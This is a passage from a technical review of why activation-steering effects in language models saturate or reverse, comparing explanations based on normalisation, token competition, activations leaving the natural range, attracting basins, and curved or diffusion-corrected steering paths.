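At α = 200, the most likely tokens included "sadness" and "despair" for depression and "cardiovascular" and "diagnostic" for medicine, in addition to the tokens for joy and mathematics listed in the section on normalisation. Some fitted their concept less well, such as "thieves" and "truth" for lying and "religious" for optimism.

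These results support the predicted shape more than the formula behind it. The formula implies that the tokens with the highest M should dominate, but this was generally true only at the final layer. At intermediate layers, where most steering takes place, M did not reliably identify the dominant tokens. Later blocks and normalisation also change the logits there, and either could make a token's probability rise and then fall. A sharper test would plot the log ratio of the probabilities of two tokens, z and z′, against α. Under the formula, this plot is a straight line with slope M(z) − M(z′), so any bend would have to come from something other than competition.

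The test of Theorem 3.6 used generated text instead of next-token probabilities. At each coefficient, the steered model wrote 32 completions for each of twelve prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether each expressed the concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but the paper's appendix describes the prediction as only partially verified, "more often true than false". Curves for lying were less clean than those for joy, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.

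The judge's instructions also limit what these curves can show. A single word linked to the concept was enough for a positive answer, even if the text made no sense, so a model that only repeated "happiness" would score 100% for joy.

Scoring errors by the judge also created a false reversal. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the score rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. Adding examples of such near misses to the judge's instructions largely removed the first rise. The same pattern would also be a sign of self-repair that begins above a threshold, so researchers should rule out this kind of scoring error first.

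### How a whole concept can reverse

In some other runs, the most likely token over a range of coefficients was a punctuation mark, and the text degenerated. The theorem rules this out by assuming that every token outside the target concept has an M of zero or less, but a real steering vector may raise the logit of an unrelated token faster than it raises the logit of any word for the concept.

Suppose we add a full stop to the three-token example, with a starting probability of 0.0001 and an M of 3, and lower the third token's starting probability to 0.8899. The concept's total probability then peaks at 0.78 near α = 3.1 and falls to 0.42 at α = 5 and 0.08 at α = 7. Competition can therefore reverse the effect of steering on a whole concept if the fastest-rising token lies outside it. If that token is a punctuation mark, the text probably breaks down, but a token from a related concept could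 dominate while the text stays coherent.

In a real model, normalisation limits this effect because it keeps the logits from growing without bound. If it held the logits in the original three-token example at their values for α = 3, the first token's probability would stay at 0.29 and the second's at 0.58, however large the coefficient became.

### Choosing what to measure

Researchers knew that words for the same idea compete for probability before they applied this idea to steering. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out that "computer" and "PC" split the probability of a single concept, so a correct answer can lose to a wrong one in a multiple-choice test. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which the correct concept has the highest total probability but the only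 wording accepted as correct is not the most probable wording.

Steering raises some tokens more than others, so the competition between them depends on the coefficient. Turner and colleagues measured the average change in each token's log-probability under their wedding vector. Most changes followed a roughly normal distribution, but a small group of tokens, mainly related to weddings, rose far more than the rest. Turner and colleagues used only one coefficient, so the result does not show that any token declines at larger coefficients.

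The simplest remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the tokens that express the concept, including capitalised forms and fragments such as "happ". In the three-token example, this turns an apparent reversal into a steady rise. Lists of phrases, like single tokens, can miss other ways of expressing the concept. The list of refusal phrases that He and colleagues used would miss a refusal in other words or in another language.

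When a question has two possible answers, researchers can measure the effect of steering by the difference between the answers' logits, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does. Other tokens don't affect this difference, so it can keep growing after both answers have become unlikely. At α = 5 in the three-token example, the first token is 17 times as likely as the third, but their combined probability is only 0.07. Studies should therefore also report the total probability of the two answers.

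Bigelow and colleagues observed a decline in a two-answer task that competition from other tokens does not explain well. When they steered beyond the range where their straight-line model worked, the average probability of the answer that matched the persona returned to about 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. If other tokens had taken most of the probability, the probabilities of both "Yes" and "No" would have fallen towards zero. We would expect a return to 50% if the language model's answer no longer depended on the question. For example, a model that always output "Yes" would score exactly 50%, because "Yes" was the matching answer for half of the statements and "No" for the other half.

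## Activations outside the range the model was trained on

During training, a layer receives only states that earlier layers computed from text. A strong steering vector can create a state that no text would produce, and later layers were not trained to handle it. On this view, the effect of steering levels off or reverses, or the text breaks down, because the steered state is outside the range of natural activations. Researchers often call this leaving the manifold, where the manifold is a thin, possibly curved region of activation space that contains most natural activations.

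The usual evidence that large coefficients push activations outside the training range is that the model's text gets worse. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that its steering effect levels off as α grows while perplexity and repetition get sharply worse, and takes this as a sign that the activations have left the manifold. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), subtracting a concept direction at a relative dose of 2 removed most of the concept and nearly all fluency in every model tested. But the normalisation and interference explanations also predict bad text at large doses, so these results don't distinguish between the explanations.

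### Preference and utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn the view into a formula and fit it to measured curves. They first separate the steered concept from the quality of the answer. For each question they take two fixed answers, A₊ and A₋, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They assume that the probability of each answer is the product of two factors: utility, the chance of a valid answer of either kind, and preference, the chance that a valid answer takes that side. Utility cancels when one probability is divided by the other, which gives

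preference log-odds = log( P(A₊) / P(A₋) )

utility log-odds = log( (P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋)) )

The preference log-odds and utility are both calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the fixed answers, so no one has to judge generated text. Repetitive output therefore can't distort the preference log-odds. Utility is a weaker measure because it is the probability of two particular answers. It also falls when the model switches to a different but coherent wording, so a drop in utility could mean either a change of voice or breakdown.

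The experiments steered Gemma-2-9B-IT at layer 20 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layer 14, using questions about psychopathy, questions about power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. The preference curves were typically nearly straight around zero, changed trend in a transitional region, and flattened in a convergence region. Utility usually peaked near zero, fell as the coefficient grew in either direction, and then levelled off.

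Since the preference curves flatten in log-odds, their saturation can't be the ordinary flattening of a probability near 100%.

### The decay factor

Xu and colleagues assume that later layers read an activation less reliably the further it lies from the manifold. They describe the average reliability at coefficient m with the decay factor

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₊ is the coefficient at which the steered state meets the manifold, L sets how far the state can move from there before reliability drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. Negative coefficients get their own three constants. The formula is a convenient smooth curve with a slow decline, and they do not derive it from the workings of a transformer. The two log-odds are then

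preference log-odds = (a·m + c)·D(m) + b

utility log-odds = c′·D(m) + b′

The constant a measures how well the steering vector aligns with the preference direction, and c is the contribution of the unsteered state. Utility has no term in a·m because the steering vector is assumed to be perpendicular to the utility direction. D is fitted separately for preference and utility.

The formulas fit well, with R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.95 in most settings. For steering vectors, R² ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 for preference and from 0.97 to 0.99 for utility.

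These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the preference formula has up to nine adjustable constants and the curves are smooth. A harder test is to fit the constants on training questions and apply them unchanged to new ones. For steering vectors, the preference R² then ranged from 0.65 to 0.99 in 17 of 18 cases and was −0.14 in the other, which is worse than always predicting the average. Some of this drop is expected, because c depends on the question and the AxBench test sets had only eight questions per concept.

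A more basic problem is that the fit includes no measurement of how far a steered activation is from natural ones. Its constants are chosen only to match the output curves. A good fit therefore shows that a factor of roughly this shape damps the effect, but not that distance from natural activations causes the damping.

### Normalisation gives the same formula

Ordinary normalisation produces exactly this kind of factor. The algebra here is a separate derivation and does not appear in *Why Steering Works*. Let v have length one, and let h⊥ be the part of h perpendicular to v. The squared length of the steered state is

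‖h + mv‖² = ‖h⊥‖² + (m + h·v)²

RMSNorm divides by this length, up to a constant, so it multiplies the state by

1/‖h + mv‖ = (1/‖h⊥‖) · (1 + (m + h·v)²/‖h⊥‖²)^(−1/2)

Up to a constant factor, this is D(m) with p = 1/2, L = ‖h⊥‖² and m₊ = −h·v. A fixed linear readout w of the normalised state is (a·m + c)·D(m), where a = w·v/‖h⊥‖ and c = w·h/‖h⊥‖. The preference formula therefore includes the direct-path curve from the section on normalisation as a special case. The utility formula describes a readout perpendicular to v, which shrinks along with the rest of the prompt's contribution.

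A good fit can't distinguish the two explanations, and neither can two other findings from Xu and colleagues. They found similar curves when they scaled small changes to the model's weights instead of a steering vector. Those changes also add a growing vector to the residual stream, so normalisation should bend their curves in the same way. Xu and colleagues also found that a slight push sometimes raises utility, and suggest that the unsteered state may not lie exactly on the manifold. Normalisation also produces this rise whenever h points slightly against v, because a small push then shortens the residual stream vector and the division enlarges its other components.

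The exponent p could help separate them. At large m, the term a·m·D(m) is proportional to m^(1 − 2p), so it approaches a constant if p = 1/2, falls back to zero if p is larger, and keeps growing if p is smaller. The table shows this term for m₊ = 0, in units of a√L.

| m/√L | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
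| 2 | 1.34 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 2.21 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 3.15 | 0.995 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

If normalisation is the cause and v is perpendicular to h, the first column is the relative dose. For p above 1/2, the peak is at m = √(L/(2p − 1)), which is √L when p = 1. A positive c can produce a peak even at p = 1/2, as in the section on normalisation, but the curve then levels off at b + a√L instead of falling to b.

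A fitted p near 1/2 would mean that normalisation on the direct path is enough to explain the curve. A value well above 1/2 would mean that something else is also reducing the effect, such as later layers processing the activations unreliably or the loss of the indirect route described earlier. The appendices of *Why Steering Works* give R² for every setting but no fitted values of p, L or m₊. The three regions don't distinguish these cases either, because a curve can flatten at its highest point or after a fall.

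The fitted L can also help distinguish the two explanations. If normalisation is the explanation, L should be almost the same, about ‖h‖², for all unit vectors nearly perpendicular to h. If the manifold explanation is right, L should be larger for directions that run along the manifold than for directions that cut across it. Comparing the fitted L with the measured length of the stream would need no new steering runs.

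### Measuring distance from natural activations

*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) measures distance from natural activations with the Mahalanobis distance. This measure scales each direction by the data's spread, so a step counts for less in directions where activations vary widely. For each layer and token, the method picks the largest α that keeps the steered activation within a set distance of examples of the target behaviour. The squared distance is quadratic in α, so this α can be computed exactly. If no α keeps the activation within that distance, the method picks the one that brings it closest. Because the method is designed to stay within the limit, it can't show what happens at greater distances.

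The distance does not always grow with steering strength, although Xu and colleagues assume that it does on average. *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models* (2026) steered ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, at layer 17. As steering grew stronger, the sequences' activations at that layer contracted towards the natural average until they were indistinguishable from those of random amino acids.

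An activation can also be unnatural because it is too close to the average. The paper treats an activation as 1,280 independent entries, so its expected squared distance from the average is 1,280, and a value far below that is as unusual as one far above it. Adding an ever longer vector can't by itself pull activations towards the average, so the contraction probably comes from the degraded sequences that steering produced. The same could happen when a language model processes its own broken text. Unnatural activations would then be partly a result of the breakdown and not only its cause.

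A single number for distance from the training range may also be too crude. In control experiments, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that vectors can change the residual stream's length and angle by the same amounts and still cause different kinds of damage.

### Attracting basins

Finlayson and colleagues looked at how later layers treat natural activations, using circular paths. For an activation x and a perpendicular direction u of length one, the path is

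γ(θ) = x·cos θ + ‖x‖·u·sin θ

Every point on this circle has the same norm as x. Points on the circle were passed through a block of layers to measure how fast the output moved as θ changed. The layers squeeze neighbouring states together where the output moves slowly and pull them apart where it moves quickly. An attracting basin is a region of slow movement bounded by ridges of fast movement. In some experiments, all of the prompt except the start token was removed, so that the results mainly reflected the MLPs.

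One study compared natural activations with synthetic ones, including random draws from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural activations. On a circle through two natural activations, each tended to lie in its own basin with a ridge between them, while two synthetic activations generally shared a basin. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, a random natural pair had a higher ridge than a random Gaussian pair 94% to 98% of the time.

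The Mahalanobis distance depends only on the mean and covariance, which are the same for the Gaussian activations as for natural ones. The Gaussian activations would therefore appear natural by this measure, even though later layers respond to them differently.

Many layers shortened the synthetic activations at first, whereas natural activations usually get longer from layer to layer. After further layers, the synthetic ones lengthened at nearly the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction that moves unusual states back towards natural ones. If they are right, leaving the natural range doesn't necessarily damage the text, and the damage should depend on how many layers remain to correct the state, which a decay factor based only on distance doesn't include.

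### Overshooting a basin

According to the basin account, steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, many tokens had two basins along the refusal direction, one for compliant answers and one for refusals. In one example, the researchers steered only the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?", moving its activation into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens landed in the refusal basin without further steering.

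On this account, the effect should change in steps as the steering coefficient grows. A small coefficient leaves the state inside the first basin and has little effect, as on an activation plateau. The effect jumps when the state crosses the ridge into the second basin, then levels off there because later layers make different states more alike. A still larger coefficient can push the state out the far side, and the effect may then reverse. The steps should be easier to see on single prompts than in an average over many, which would look smooth because the state crosses the ridges at different coefficients on different prompts.

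Steering could overshoot the target basin at ordinary strengths. In a hypothetical case, the basin's centre is 40° from the original activation and its far edge is 60° away. Adding a perpendicular steering vector would turn the activation to the centre if the vector were 0.84 times the activation's original length, and to the far edge if it were 1.73 times that length. If the far edge were more than 90° away, a perpendicular vector of any length could not overshoot it.

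Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese at layer 16. Their steering vector was the difference between the average activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia. They compared the untuned vector with three ways of choosing its strength. The first used a single strength tuned on 1,000 tokens. The second, the adaptive method, chose a strength for each token that placed its activation at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. The third tried different strengths on each token and kept the best, which gives an upper limit. The table shows the share of most likely next tokens that were Chinese or belonged to another script, on 10,000 tokens from each source. The rest, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

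| Strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16% | 18.74% | 59.23% | 58.61% |
| Tuned, same for all tokens | 11.18% | 8.18% | 68.07% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 10.55% | 6.61% | 69.10% | 77.94% |
| Best for each token | 4.43% | 3.92% | 79.13% | 82.36% |

The adaptive method's advantage over the tuned strength is statistically significant but small. For non-Chinese output, it closes 9% of the gap between the tuned strength and the best possible one on Wikipedia, and 37% on web text. The position of the basin therefore partly predicts the best strength, particularly on text unlike the tuning data, but most of the variation between tokens comes from something else.

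The results are also weak evidence for overshoot. They show that no single strength suits every token, but not whether the tuned strength was too high or too low where it failed. The adaptive method might do better just because it adjusts the steering strength to the length of each activation, which would not require basins. Rotating every activation by the same angle would be a good control for this. A direct test of overshoot would be to increase α on single prompts and check whether the log-odds start to fall when the state crosses the far ridge.

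### Steering along curved paths

If a straight push fails because it leaves the natural range, a curved path that stays inside should postpone the decline.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares straight and curved steering paths on questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven possible answers form a loop. The researchers replaced the model's activation with points along either a straight line between the averages for two days or a curve fitted through all seven averages.

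Probability moved through the days in order on the curved path, but jumped between non-adjacent days on the straight path. Near the midpoint of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the distance from the model's natural outputs, summed along the path, was on average 2.8 times as large for the straight path as for the curved one.

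This is good causal evidence that a model can incorrectly process activations that lie between natural ones. The comparison somewhat favours the curved path, because that path was built to pass through the averages for the intervening days. It also does not test large coefficients, because both paths stop at a natural activation.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allows any steering strength. The method uses polynomial kernel PCA to map activations to new coordinates in which curved data lie flatter. It then moves the activation in a straight line in those coordinates and maps the result back, which gives a curved path in the original space. Finally, it adds back, unchanged, the part of the activation that the new coordinates didn't capture.

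Raval and colleagues measured how far steered points were from their nearest neighbours in artificial data with a known curvature. Straight steering moved points further away as the steering strength and the curvature increased. At high curvature, the curved method moved them about a third as far away as straight steering did.

Part of this advantage comes from how the method is built. In the artificial experiments, the map back to the original space returns a weighted average of training points, which can't lie outside the region they span. As the strength grows, the weights concentrate on the most extreme training point, so the push stops growing. If a steering curve did not decline under this method, that could be because the steering had stopped getting stronger. A fairer comparison would cap the straight push at the same size.

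The language-model experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. The table gives the largest percentage-point increase in the probability of the target answer for four behaviours with two possible answers.

| Model and path | Accepting correction | Power-seeking | Self-awareness | Wealth-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, straight | 21 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| Llama, curved | 17 | 47 | 24 | 28 |
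| Phi, straight | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Phi, curved | 93.4 | 14.9 | 25.4 | 6.7 |

Curved steering had the higher maximum in seven of the eight comparisons. The results for tone in longer answers were mixed. In Llama, straight steering did better on three of four traits, including rudeness, where it raised a judge's score by 85.7 points, compared with 26.1 for curved steering. In Phi, curved steering did better on two traits, worse on one and the same on the fourth.

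We would expect a higher maximum if the curved path postponed the decline, but a better direction would also raise the maximum. Raval and colleagues found that different clusters of activations need different steering directions. A single straight vector has to be a compromise between them, while the curved method adapts to each, which could help at every strength. The tiny effects of straight steering in Phi also suggest a poor vector or too small a coefficient, since a vector that pushed activations too far should have had a larger effect at lower strengths. The comparison would be evidence about the decline only if it also reported the distance from natural activations in the two language models, but the paper measures that distance only on artificial data.

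Their evidence that activation space is curved also has a weakness. They compare the length of the shortest path between two activations with the straight-line distance, and treat a ratio other than 1 as a sign that the space is curved. But they measure the path in the units of the original space and the straight line in those of a compressed one. A flat space would give a ratio of 2 if its compressed version were half the size.

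### Pulling the steered state back

Another approach still moves the activation in a straight line, then corrects the result. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, on a billion residual-stream activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. After adding a steering vector, they mix the steered activation with an equal share of noise and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. This tends to preserve the activation's broad content while replacing details that natural activations would not have.

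Corrected steering reached higher concept scores than uncorrected steering at the same level of fluency, both for 500 randomly chosen SAE features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and for vectors for three personality traits in its instruction-tuned version. In sentiment experiments on a smaller Llama model, the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation, and it helped more when it used a diffusion model trained with more compute.

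This improvement is the best evidence that unnatural states cause some of the damage. Weaker steering can't explain it, because the uncorrected results already cover a range of coefficients. The improvement also appears at the coefficients where the steered states should be least natural. However, the correction treats each token separately and doesn't take the prompt into account, so it can make a state look natural in general without making it suit the text.

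The experiment provides less evidence about saturation and reversal, because it compares concept scores with fluency, not the coefficient. Correction may improve fluency without raising the limit on the concept's effect. A researcher could test this by plotting preference log-odds against the angle between the state and the steering vector v, with and without correction. At any given angle, normalisation caps the direct effect of v in the same way in both cases. If corrected states had higher log-odds at the same angle, and the decline began later, unnatural activations would be limiting the steering effect itself.
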